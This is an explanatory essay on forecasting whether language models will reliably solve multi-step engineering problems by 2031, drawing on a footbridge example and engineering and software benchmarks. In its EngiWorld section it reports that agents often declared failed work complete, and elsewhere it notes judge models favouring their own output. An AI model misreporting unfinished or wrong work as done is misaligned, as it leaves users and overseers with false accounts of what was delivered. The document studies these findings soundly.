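# Forecasting whether language models will reliably solve multi-step engineering problems

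## What is being forecast

The forecast is that by the end of 2031, language models will reliably solve engineering problems that take many dependent steps. It covers software and physical engineering (civil, mechanical and electrical). A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it one token, or small piece of a word, at a time. The text can be prose, arithmetic, program code or the input file for a piece of engineering software. How likely the forecast is to come true depends a good deal on what "reliably" and "solve" mean, and people can mean quite different things by them.

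Developers train a model in two main stages. In pre-training, they run it over billions or trillions of examples and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. In the notation of *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), they maximise the sum of log P(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁) over every position t, where xₜ is the token at that position. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose results a program can score automatically, such as an arithmetic problem with a known answer or code with tests, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This has become the standard method wherever such checking is possible, according to *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025).

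A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act over many steps. For example, it can open a file, run a calculation, read the result, change something and run it again. The software around the model that supplies the tools, memory and instructions is its harness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, calls this "scaffolding".

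### A footbridge in twenty steps

The example in this section is an invented town that wants a small steel footbridge over a main road. The bridge's dimensions follow British practice. Most come from *Design of steel footbridges*, an industry guide from SteelConstruction.info. The pedestrian load and the deflection limit are typical values from CBDG, a British concrete-bridge group. Highways England's *CD 353 Design criteria for footbridges* contains the official requirements.

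| Step | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the site survey | Road 21 m wide, level ground, a gas main on one side |
| 2 | Set walkway width and parapet height | 2.0 m and 1.15 m |
| 3 | Set the span | 21 m plus 4.5 m on each side: 30 m |
| 4 | Set the clearance above the road | 5.7 m |
| 5 | Choose the type of structure | Two steel trusses (lattice frames) with the walkway between them at the bottom |
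| 6 | Lay out ramps and stairs | At 1 in 20, about 120 m of ramp at each end |
| 7 | Calculate the loads | Pedestrians at 5 kN/m² (about half a tonne per square metre), self-weight, wind, temperature |
| 8 | Choose the depth and layout of the trusses | About 1.25 m deep |
| 9 | Calculate the force in every member | Computer analysis of the whole frame |
| 10 | Choose a steel section for every member | Hollow sections, few different sizes |
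| 11 | Check the top members against sideways buckling | Depends on how stiffly the deck holds them |
| 12 | Design the welded connections | Every joint in both trusses |
| 13 | Design the deck | Steel plate 6 or 8 mm thick |
| 14 | Calculate the deflection | Limit 1/250 of the span: 120 mm |
| 15 | Check vibration | Needed if the vertical frequency is below 5 Hz |
| 16 | Design bearings and expansion joints | Room for about 24 mm of movement |
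| 17 | Design columns and foundations | Clear of the gas main |
| 18 | Check the whole design against the codes | Eurocodes and CD 353 |
| 19 | Produce the drawings and the plan for erection | One 30 m piece, which needs special permission to travel by road |
| 20 | Estimate the cost | Steel, ramps, foundations, road closure |

Twenty steps is a convenient count. The European guideline *Design of Footbridges* (2008) uses several steps for the vibration check alone, starting from the structure's natural frequencies.

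A multi-step engineering problem requires a sequence of dependent calculations, choices and checks, so an early error makes later results wrong. In the bridge design, for example, pedestrians at 5 kN/m² on a walkway 2 m wide produce a load of w = 10 kN per metre. For a span L supported at each end, the greatest bending moment, which governs the forces in the trusses, is wL²/8, or 1,125 kNm at 30 m. If the agent mistakenly uses a span of 25 m in step 9 while the drawings keep 30 m, it calculates a moment of 781 kNm, which is 31% too low. Because deflection grows with the fourth power of the span, it also calculates less than half the true deflection for the same truss. Even if the agent does every later step correctly, the design will still be wrong.

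The steps also depend on one another. If the deflection exceeds 120 mm, the designer has to return to step 8 and stiffen the trusses. A choice at step 5 that adds 10 cm between the walkway and the underside of the bridge lengthens each ramp by 2 m. Software engineering has similar problems, such as moving a company's accounts to a new database without losing a record. But a software developer can usually run tests along the way and undo a bad step, whereas footbridge designers don't build a trial version first.

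### Three claims that sound alike

A prediction that AI will soon "do engineering" may mean only that models will do better in 2031 than today on some range of tasks. A larger claim is that they will solve a class of problems, such as designing small steel footbridges over roads, at a stated reliability by a stated date. The claim that a model will solve one particular problem, the town's own bridge, including the gas main, requires still stronger evidence.

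Suppose that agents get 40 out of 100 footbridges right today and 70 out of 100 by the end of 2031. Models will have improved a great deal, but a forecast of 95% reliability on footbridges will have failed, and the 70% success rate won't tell us whether an agent got the town's bridge right. Evidence of improvement makes success on a class of problems more likely, and success on the class makes success on any one problem in it more likely, but both inferences need other evidence to settle the remaining uncertainty.

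Much of the evidence of improvement comes from benchmarks and time horizons. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% version in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A two-hour time horizon measures task difficulty. It does not mean that an agent can work unattended for two hours or do any task a professional can do in that time.

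An average success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 with a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. "About half" was therefore often the wrong success rate to expect on a particular task. Researchers call such capability uneven or "jagged", meaning that a model can be strong at one task and weak at another that people find no harder.

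The claim about one bridge does not imply the claim about the class, since an agent that fails on most footbridges might still get this one right. The claim about one bridge is harder to support because it depends so much on local facts, including whether anybody tries. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for forecasters, gives the example of a superhuman player of the video game Angry Birds. Few people were interested in the yearly competition, so when such a player would arrive depended on whether someone with money and skill decided to work on it, and hardly at all on progress in AI. Similarly, a town that already employs a good bridge engineer may never give its problem to an agent.

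### What has to be settled before the question has an answer

The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a large forecasting website, include a test from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and state definitely whether the event happened. "Will language models reliably solve multi-step engineering problems by the end of 2031?" fails because the clairvoyant would see thousands of agents working on thousands of designs, some good and some not, and would have to ask what counts as reliably solving such problems.

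Simpler questions than this one have been hard to resolve. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between two people on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for under $100. Near the deadline, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to decide.

A forecast about engineering must first specify which problems count. The class could be as narrow as simple 30 m spans on level ground or as wide as everything a bridge office receives in a year. A forecast about a wider class is more interesting but harder to support, because a more general inference from a score requires stronger conditions and more extensive evidence. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) takes this trade-off from the theory of educational testing.

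The success rate to be forecast here is the share of attempts, across the range of problems that matter, in which the whole result is correct and usable. The share of individual requirements met can be much higher. Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report in *PLE*, a benchmark of professional tasks in physical engineering, that the best-scoring system's work on one group of design tasks met 91% of the constraints on average, but only 41.3% of the items it delivered met every hard constraint, which are those concerning safety and feasibility.

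The number of attempts allowed also matters. When Han and colleagues ran the same system on the same task three times, the best and worst scores differed by an average of 15.4 points, so success is much easier to achieve when the best of ten tries counts than when only one try is allowed.

The question also has to specify what human help and tools are allowed. An engineer who glances at the span after step 3 may catch an error that would spoil the seventeen steps that follow. Even without human help, the harness changes results by up to 12.1 points for a single model in the same tests. The budget matters too, because a larger one can pay for repeated attempts and for somebody to choose among them. The question also has to name a judge, such as a licensed engineer, a checking program or another language model, and specify whether the town must be able to pay to use the model on 31 December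 2031 or whether it is enough for the model to exist in a laboratory.

Here are two wordings for the footbridge:

*Loose:* By 31 December 2031, will an agent have designed a steel footbridge that passes its code checks?

The strict version of the question is whether an agent on public sale on 31 December 2031 will be able to design footbridges over roads reliably. The agent is given only the site documents for 100 new footbridges, with one attempt at each and no human help. It must produce at least 95 complete designs that two independent licensed engineers would approve without changes, at under $500 per design.

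The loose question resolves as yes if an agent succeeds once on an easy site, even after a thousand attempts and with an engineer's help. If the best agent on sale gets 80 of the 100 bridges right that same day, the strict question resolves as no. Both answers would be correct, but the first would probably be reported as "AI can design bridges" and the second as "AI cannot design bridges." Metaculus, in its *Question Approval Checklist*, asks moderators to watch for headlines that are stronger or weaker than the resolution criteria.

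A footbridge design could pass its code checks and still vibrate too much when people walk on it. New Steel Construction's *AD 428*, a technical note on the type of truss chosen at step 5, warns designers of narrow footbridges about a combined sideways and twisting vibration that the Eurocodes and their British annexes did not fully address. Some recently built bridges needed dampers or extra stiffening because people had set them moving by walking off-centre or deliberately shaking the deck.

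### The chain of inference

Nobody can test a model of 2031, so a forecaster has to reason in several steps from measurements of earlier models. Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, distinguished at least three steps in the use of any test score. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) lists them as scoring, generalization to further tasks of the same kind, and extrapolation beyond the test. As Kane put it, "A chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link," so good evidence for the later steps does not make up for an early step that lacks support.

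Reynolds (2026) adds in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that inferences that are sound individually may not combine to support a conclusion. One study may establish something about a model and another something about a workplace, but the two may share only a word, such as "legal" or "engineering". For example, vendors advertised legal-research software as free of hallucinations (invented information) based on how they had built it, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

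For the five-year forecast the links are roughly these:

1. The scores of today's models are right: the graders marked the work correctly, and the models had not met the answers in training.
2. The same models would do about as well on new tasks of the same kind.
3. Scores over past years form a trend, and the trend continues to the end of 2031.
4. Progress on the measured tasks carries over to the engineering problems in question.
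5. Success at the measured rate, often 50%, leads by then to success at the rate that users need.
6. What holds for the class holds for the particular problem.

Reynolds tests a join by asking whether the two sides agree in object, population, conditions, outcome and period. A METR time horizon and the town's bridge project differ in all five. METR tests a model in a harness of its own choosing, mostly on self-contained software tasks, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, in 2026 at the latest. The town needs an agent with structural-analysis software to work from a real survey in 2031 and produce a design that an engineer will sign. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a forecaster who applies the software figure directly to footbridges could be wrong by a factor of a hundred before making any assumption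 about the next five years.

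## How well models solve engineering problems now

On two realistic tests of physical engineering from autumn 2026, the best agents get about half of the points. Models already did better than that on most textbook problems a year earlier, and in software engineering they now score close to the maximum on the best-known benchmark. Some of these scores are shares of correct answers and others are shares of points, so they aren't directly comparable. A design can also earn many points without being safe to build.

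### Textbook problems

*EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts engineering problems into three levels, illustrated with a drone. At level 1, the model has to calculate the energy the drone uses when it runs at 200 W for 30 minutes, which takes one formula and a change of units (360,000 joules). At level 2, the model has to decide whether an 8,000 mAh, 11.1 V battery will last for a 6 km flight at 30 km/h. The drone uses 180 W on the flat second half and 20% more on the uphill first half. The model has to work out the flight time (12 minutes), the energy for each half (21.6 watt-hours uphill and 18 on the flat) and the battery's capacity (88.8 watt-hours) to conclude that the battery will last. At level 3, the model has to design a delivery drone that balances range, payload and cost, and there is no single right answer.

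Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models, none newer than 2025. Most of them got between 70% and 90% of the level 1 problems right. At level 2, the best models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, stayed above 80%, while many small models fell below 40%. The researchers then changed the numbers and wording of the problems to check whether models had succeeded only because they had seen the problems before. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell by 1.2%, while that of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, fell by 11.4%. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose by 16.6% when the researchers supplied the relevant formulas, and by a further 15.5% when they reduced the problems to pure mathematics. This suggests that much of the difficulty for the weaker models was in turning a description into a calculation.

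*EngChain* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) is a more demanding textbook test. It has 90 problem templates in chemical, electrical and mechanical engineering. A program filled each template with 15 sets of random but physically plausible numbers, so a model could not have memorised the answers. Answers within 1% of the true value counted as correct. The best of 11 models got 63.1% right. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.6% on intermediate problems and 45.2% on advanced ones, in which the result of each step feeds the next. The advanced problems also need more concepts and harder mathematics, so the lower score can't be attributed to the longer chain of steps alone.

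Surprisingly, two small models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, shared first place ahead of the full-sized GPT-5, possibly because Gull and colleagues limited every answer to 4,096 tokens, which may have cut short the models that reason at length. They also compared the models' working, step by step, with a reference solution, and the best score was only 19.3%. These low scores are weak evidence for their conclusion that models often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. When GPT-4o reviewed 4,118 steps by Gemini 2.5 Pro that did not match the reference, it judged 74% of them to be valid alternatives. Of the genuine errors, 59% were conceptual, such as choosing the wrong formula, and 14% were calculation mistakes.

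*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) is broader, with 57,750 questions and answers from nine fields of engineering. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 averaged above 4.30 out of 5. The benchmark includes definitions and explanations as well as calculations and preliminary designs. It intentionally excludes compliance with local codes and the responsibility of an engineer who signs a design, which make up almost all of step 18 of the footbridge project.

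These results are all for models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. Han and colleagues already count EngiBench among the benchmarks close to saturation, the point at which the best models' scores are too high to distinguish between them. Textbook problems are a poor test of the limits of current models.

### Designs without an answer key

A design problem can have many acceptable solutions, so a grader can't simply compare a proposal with one right answer. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses simulation to grade designs. Its benchmark, EngDesign, has 101 design tasks in nine fields, some of them in computing. If the task is to design a controller that holds a tank of liquid at a set temperature, a program extracts the design from the model's answer, simulates it, and measures how quickly the temperature settles and how far it overshoots.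 A design passes if it meets every requirement.

The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34.4% of the time. All 12 models failed every task in analogue circuit design. The models were also inconsistent. Of the tasks that o3 passed at least once in three attempts, it passed 61% all three times. Guo and colleagues examined the failures of three other models and found that the most common causes were missing engineering knowledge and broken constraints. Pure calculation errors made up 9% or less.

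Feedback improved the results. On a subset of 71 tasks, the model received its score and the simulator's log after each attempt and then revised its design. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60% of the tasks. This looks much more like how engineers work, and a single attempt without feedback probably understates what o3 could do with the right tools. However, the feedback came from the same program that decided the final grade. On a real project, a bridge designer can run a structural analysis repeatedly, but no program will check whether she has overlooked a gas main.

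Level 3 of EngiBench compares models with people on 43 open-ended problems from modelling competitions. On the competitions' own marking criteria, the best models tested, all from 2025, scored about 7.0, while prize-winning entrants and top students averaged 8.58. According to Zhou and colleagues, models were best at picking out the relevant information and weak at applying specialist knowledge and allowing for uncertainty, for instance by keeping a reserve in the drone's battery.

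### Eighty-five jobs that a firm could bill for

EngDesign puts the whole specification in the question, but an engineer in a firm usually starts from a folder of documents, some of them out of date. Physical-Engineering's Last Exam (PLE), the benchmark by Han and colleagues that was the source of the 41.3% in the previous section, is meant to reproduce that situation. Each of its 85 tasks gives the agent a project's files, 61 on average and as many as 207, including superseded revisions and irrelevant sheets. The agent has up to six hours, without internet access, to produce something a firm could bill for, such as a memo, a cable schedule or a 3D model.

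In one task, a colleague wants part of a cost estimate checked against the plans before the estimate goes to a surety broker, who arranges a financial guarantee for the project. The agent has to compare a spreadsheet with a hydraulic report and three drainage sheets from a nine-sheet set of plans, apply the stated pricing rules and write a memo. The memo must give the corrected subtotal, the revised figure for the bond and a table that traces every change to the sheet it comes from. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to find the right quantities and notice where two documents disagree.

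Practising engineers wrote 44 of the tasks, including this one, and a checklist for each. One check here is that the memo's subtotal is exactly $1,303,717.70. Important numbers like that count ten times as much as a point of presentation, and the score is the weighted share of checks passed. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, marks the work.

For the other 41 tasks, engineers wrote the brief, agents assembled the files and the marking program, and engineers then checked the result. Most of these tasks use the formula

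s = 0.4p + 0.6GO′

where p is the share of all constraints that the design meets. G is 1 if the design meets every hard constraint and 0 if it breaks any of them. O′ measures how good the design is, often by its cost. It runs from 0 for a plain design that meets the rules to 1 for one that reaches the theoretical optimum.

The formula rewards economical design, as Han and colleagues intend, but its scores make it hard to tell whether a design is usable. A plain design that meets every constraint gets 0.4. A design that meets 91% of the constraints but violates a safety constraint gets 0.4 × 0.91, or about 0.36. The scores differ by less than 0.04, although the town could build only the first bridge.

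Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, running in the company's Claude Code harness, had the best score on the whole benchmark, 50.6%. Its attempts took 63 minutes and cost $17.18 on average. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 48.3% at about half the cost, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 45.2% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 43.2%. The order of the top two is weak evidence of which is better, since one of them also graded the attempts. Han and colleagues tried Gemini 4 Argon as a judge and found that each judge slightly favoured its own work. On the tasks with checklists, the two judges' preferences added up to 2.3 points.

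Scores varied widely around the 50.6% average. The top system scored below 50% on 48 of the 85 tasks and above 90% on seven, and every run of two tasks scored zero. The system averaged 69.9% in civil engineering and 40.5% in mechanical engineering. In structural engineering, the town's concern, it averaged 46.6%, but on only ten tasks, all from the group that agents helped to build.

The top system scored zero in only 11 of 255 runs, and it lost most of its points on hard constraints. It averaged 48.0% on the second group of tasks. Under the scoring formula, about 36 of those 48 points came from meeting most of the listed constraints, and unsafe designs can earn that credit too.

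The benchmark is also probably harder than ordinary engineering work. While building the second group of tasks, Han and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 attempt each one and revised any task on which it did too well. Engineers then made tasks harder where they could. Results on tasks chosen this way don't measure how often models fail at engineering work in general. The paper also doesn't report a score for human engineers, and a person working alone in one sitting probably wouldn't meet every constraint in 61 files.

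The task selection also makes progress harder to measure. The researchers picked tasks that Claude Opus 5 in particular found hard, which may account for some of the gain from its 42.6% to its successor's 50.6%. Selection less easily explains the gap between two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 14.2% and Gemini 4 Argon at 43.2%.

### Working inside engineering software

PLE mostly tests what an agent can do with documents, code and calculations. In *EngiWorld*, Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can operate the programs engineers use, such as AutoCAD for drawings, SolidWorks for mechanical parts, Abaqus for stress analysis and Revit for buildings. Their benchmark has 1,301 tasks in 26 programs, but they ran seven models on only 306 tasks to save money. The agent typed commands and scripts in about half of those tasks, and worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard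 in the rest.

The scoring is much stricter than PLE's. A task usually has several criteria, and the agent gets 1 if its work meets all of them and 0 otherwise. Only the optimisation tasks give partial credit, and only to designs that pass every feasibility check. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 44.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6.

| What the agent has to do | Tasks | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
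|---|---|---|---|
| Build, change or simulate a design in one given program | 175 | 50.3 | 44.6 |
| Choose a suitable program and do the task in it | 28 | 25.0 | 17.9 |
| Build a model from engineering drawings | 36 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Improve a design within constraints | 33 | 32.8 | 36.4 |
| Carry a design through several given programs | 24 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Solve a problem on a computer with no engineering software installed, by any means | 10 | 50.0 | 40.0 |

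Only 6 of 168 runs succeeded on work across several programs, counting all seven models, but this low rate may partly reflect how the tasks were specified. Gao and colleagues set four of the same design problems in two versions. One prescribed which programs to use, in which order, and 18 files to hand over. The other asked for a single file with the finished 3D model and let the agent choose the method. All 28 runs of the prescribed version failed, while 13 of 28 runs of the free version succeeded.

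One of these problems was to design a plastic mount for a circuit board used to calibrate a thermal camera. The mount needs a tray, a separate lid, four hollow posts to hold the board and a 36 mm opening above each of two heaters, and the connectors must stay accessible. In the prescribed version, the agent takes the board's dimensions from a circuit design program, builds the enclosure in a second program, assembles the parts and checks clearances in a third, and makes a picture in a fourth. Gemini 3.7 Flash failed this version because its log of the programs it had used was 478 bytes long and the minimum was 500. In the free version, it and three other models built mounts that passed every geometric check. GPT-5.6 Sol failed because of an engineering error. It left 3.7 cubic millimetres of material in a mounting hole, where the limit was 0.1, and reported that the job was finished.

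So an engineer might have accepted some of the work that scored zero. In another failed run, the agent applied a load as a pressure of 11.1 MPa on a face of 30 by 3 mm. This gave the correct total of 1 kN, but the task called for the load to be applied as a force. Other failures were real, such as a drawing that lost its scale when moved between programs. An engineer would have to repair the drawing before using it.

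How runs failed matters more for reliability than how many failed. In 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs and 74% of Claude Opus 5's, the agent declared the work complete, which leaves someone else to discover that the design is wrong. The weaker models more often ran out of turns, a failure that is obvious to the user.

Gao and colleagues give no human score. Their sample also weights every combination of program, kind of task and interface about equally, regardless of how common it is in practice, so 44.7 is not an estimate of the share of engineering work that agents can do. The result is already somewhat dated, because the seven models tested did not include Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, three of the top four in PLE. PLE covers Claude Fable 5 but not Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, and its freely downloadable models are mostly old. For example, it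 includes Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored under 6%, while Gao and colleagues tested the newer Kimi K3.

### Software engineering

The record in software is much longer. In October 2023, Jimenez and colleagues introduced SWE-bench, which tests models on real problems that users had reported in public software projects. A model solves a task if the project's tests pass after it changes the code. The best model at the time solved 1.96% of the tasks. Three years later, the leading agents have nearly saturated SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 human-checked tasks that OpenAI published in 2024. The improvement is very large, even though the two results are not directly comparable. The 1.96% was measured on the full set of tasks, with models that could not run the code or try again.

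OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, the tests reject correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). An agent that scores much above 84% has therefore passed some tests that a correct solution could fail. It may have done so by luck or from memory, since the audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI found many broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro too, a harder benchmark of the same kind. The much newer benchmarks for physical engineering probably contain errors as well, since these software benchmarks have so many even though their makers could run the tests and read the code.

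Better evidence about long tasks comes from outside the benchmarks. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, described using agents to port it to the programming language Rust in 11 days. A port of this size requires a very large number of changes that depend on one another. It also suits agents unusually well, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and any test that passed before should pass afterwards. Sumner supervised the work, so the port is better evidence of what an expert can do with agents than of what agents can do alone.

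### Why physical engineering lags behind

Automatic tests are probably the largest difference between software and other engineering. A coding agent can run a project's tests in minutes, see what broke and try again, and developers can use the same tests to train the next model. Naser and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring does not carry over to other engineering, where a single pass-or-fail test seldom captures whether the work is correct. Han and colleagues give the example of two cable lists for a building that both satisfy every rule in the electrical code, although one costs over 20% more to install.

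EngDesign, EngiWorld and much of PLE check physical engineering automatically, with simulators and programs that measure the finished model. But somebody has to write a new checker for each task and make sure that it is right. Han and colleagues paid engineers an average of $4,663 for each task they wrote from scratch. In software, thousands of public projects already come with tests that their developers wrote for their own purposes.

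Engineering also has less public training data than software. Public repositories contain code along with its tests, the faults users reported and the changes that fixed them. Engineering firms rarely publish all the drawings, calculations, letters and rejected versions for a building. To build PLE, engineers invented projects, and the agents that collected real documents could use only those whose licences allowed it. Developers who want to train models on such work face the same shortage on a larger scale.

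Much of physical engineering is also about shape and position. In one PLE task, the agent gets the plans of a hall with 128 equipment cabinets and must run cable trays, power lines, chilled-water pipes and sprinkler pipes through the space under the ceiling. A single serious collision brings the score to zero. The EngiWorld scores show that models handle drawings better than one might expect, partly because those tasks use programs that agents operate well. On the same programs, agents keep 68% of their usual score when they have to work from drawings. Looking at a picture of their own work doesn't always help agents, since it can show that a hole is in the right place but not that it has exactly the right depth.

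Programming is done in text, which is what language models produce, but many engineering programs are designed for a person using a mouse. Every model that Gao and colleagues tested did worse with mouse and keyboard than with typed commands. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 48.3 with typed commands, almost the same as Claude Opus 5, but only 2.0 with mouse and keyboard. This gap could close quickly if software companies let agents operate their programs by command, and the low mouse scores would then no longer matter for those programs.

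Legal codes will be a more persistent obstacle. A design has to satisfy the edition of the code that applies at the site, along with any requirements from the client and the local authority, and a licensed engineer has to take responsibility for it. PLE tests part of this by asking the agent to list every requirement it has applied, with the clause and the value, and its marking program compares the list with the source documents. It doesn't test the engineer's sign-off. An engineer who signs an agent's design has to check it closely enough to find the one hard constraint in thirty that it breaks, and that time adds to the design's cost.

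## Why long chains of steps fail, and what reliability requires

A footbridge design that takes 20 steps is wrong if any step contains a mistake that nobody catches. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.95, if no mistakes are caught, the agent produces a correct design with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

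To get 95% of bridges right, the agent needs p = 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.9974. That is one mistake in 390 steps, whereas the agent above makes one in 20. For a 200-step project, the same success rate requires no more than about one mistake in 3,900 steps.

Checking makes an agent much more likely to succeed, even if the agent makes as many initial mistakes as before. If a checker catches 90% of the mistakes in time to repair them, the share of steps that stay wrong falls from 5% to 0.5%. The agent then gets all 20 steps right with probability 0.995²⁰, or about 90%.

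| Mistakes caught and repaired | Steps that stay wrong | Correct bridges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 36% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 60% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 90% |
| 95% | 0.25% | 95% |

The 50% row could describe a checker that tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. If a model misreads the width of the road on the survey, a second copy of the model may misread it too. A structural-analysis program won't find the mistake either, because it analyses the bridge using the length it is given.

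### The argument that long outputs are doomed

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied this arithmetic to tokens at a debate in March 2023. One of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". "Autoregressive" means that each token depends on the ones before it. If every token has a small chance of taking the answer off course for good, the probability of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with length. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, a model gets a 1,000-token answer right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer right about once in 22,000 attempts.

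Experiments from the same year seemed to support this pessimism. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* describes how Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues tested models on problems that combine the answers to smaller problems. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4%. It always solved a logic puzzle about two houses with two attributes each, but solved only 10% of puzzles with four houses and four attributes, and never solved the classic version with five of each. The team also trained GPT-3 further on 1.8 million multiplications. It then did well on problems like those in its training, but was right only 2% of the time when multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one, a combination it had not seen in that order.

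These results are now mostly of historical interest for engineering, because an agent can multiply by running a line of code. In December 2024, Binghui Peng and colleagues proved that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, cannot solve certain complicated problems of this type. A larger model can solve harder ones, but there are always problems beyond it. We can't tell from the proof whether a 20-step bridge design is one of them. In other theoretical work, researchers found that models can solve a wider class of problems when they write out intermediate steps.

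LeCun's argument assumes that every step has the same independent chance of success and that the model never corrects a mistake, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states explicitly. Neither assumption holds in general. Most tokens in a design memo could be different without making the design wrong, and an agent that gets an absurd deflection from its analysis can go back and find the wrong input. But when errors depend on one another, reliability can also be lower than the formula predicts.

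Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving each model a list that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The model didn't need to plan anything or know any facts. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of still being right fell below 50% within 15 turns.

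To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers altered the record of earlier turns to make a chosen share of the totals wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more often the models were wrong at turn 100. Larger models were more accurate with a long record, but errors in it still affected them. The errors did not affect Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

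Written reasoning also increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could do no more than six. With it, GPT-5 did 2,176 at a success rate of at least 80%, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in 10,000 additions.

Sinha and colleagues use the same formula as LeCun but reach a more optimistic conclusion, that models can improve quickly on long tasks while their scores on short tasks hardly change. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with 50% probability is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is about 14 at p = 0.95, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. A single-step benchmark would show the improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 as a gain of 0.9 percentage points, although the model could now complete tasks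 ten times as long.

Adding numbers is a poor stand-in for engineering. Sinha and colleagues say that improving on their task is necessary but not sufficient for completing long real-world tasks. They gave the model a correct plan, and ordinary spreadsheet software could have done the addition without error. But many steps in the footbridge project are choices, such as the type of structure, and the agent often can't tell from the next step whether it chose badly.

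### The half-life of an agent

It is hard to say how many steps a real task has. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses the time a skilled human would need instead. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time. Its success rate then falls like the activity of a radioactive material:

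success rate = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and T₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon, which acts as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

The model also predicts the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. Ord calculated that if horizons kept doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

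METR's estimates show a larger gap between 50% and 80% than Ord's model predicts:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | At least 5 h 09 min | 3 h 06 min |

For Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon is about an eleventh of the 50% horizon, and for Claude Mythos Preview it is at most about a fifth. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that it was between a quarter and a sixth for earlier models. These ratios suggest that agents are less reliable on fairly short tasks than a constant failure rate implies, though the 80% figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear.

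METR calculates the 50% and 80% horizons from a single smooth curve with two parameters, fitted to an agent's results on tasks of all lengths. If a new model solves more of the very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon even if the model does no worse on short tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes therefore partly reflects its results on tasks many hours long. Its 50% horizon is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

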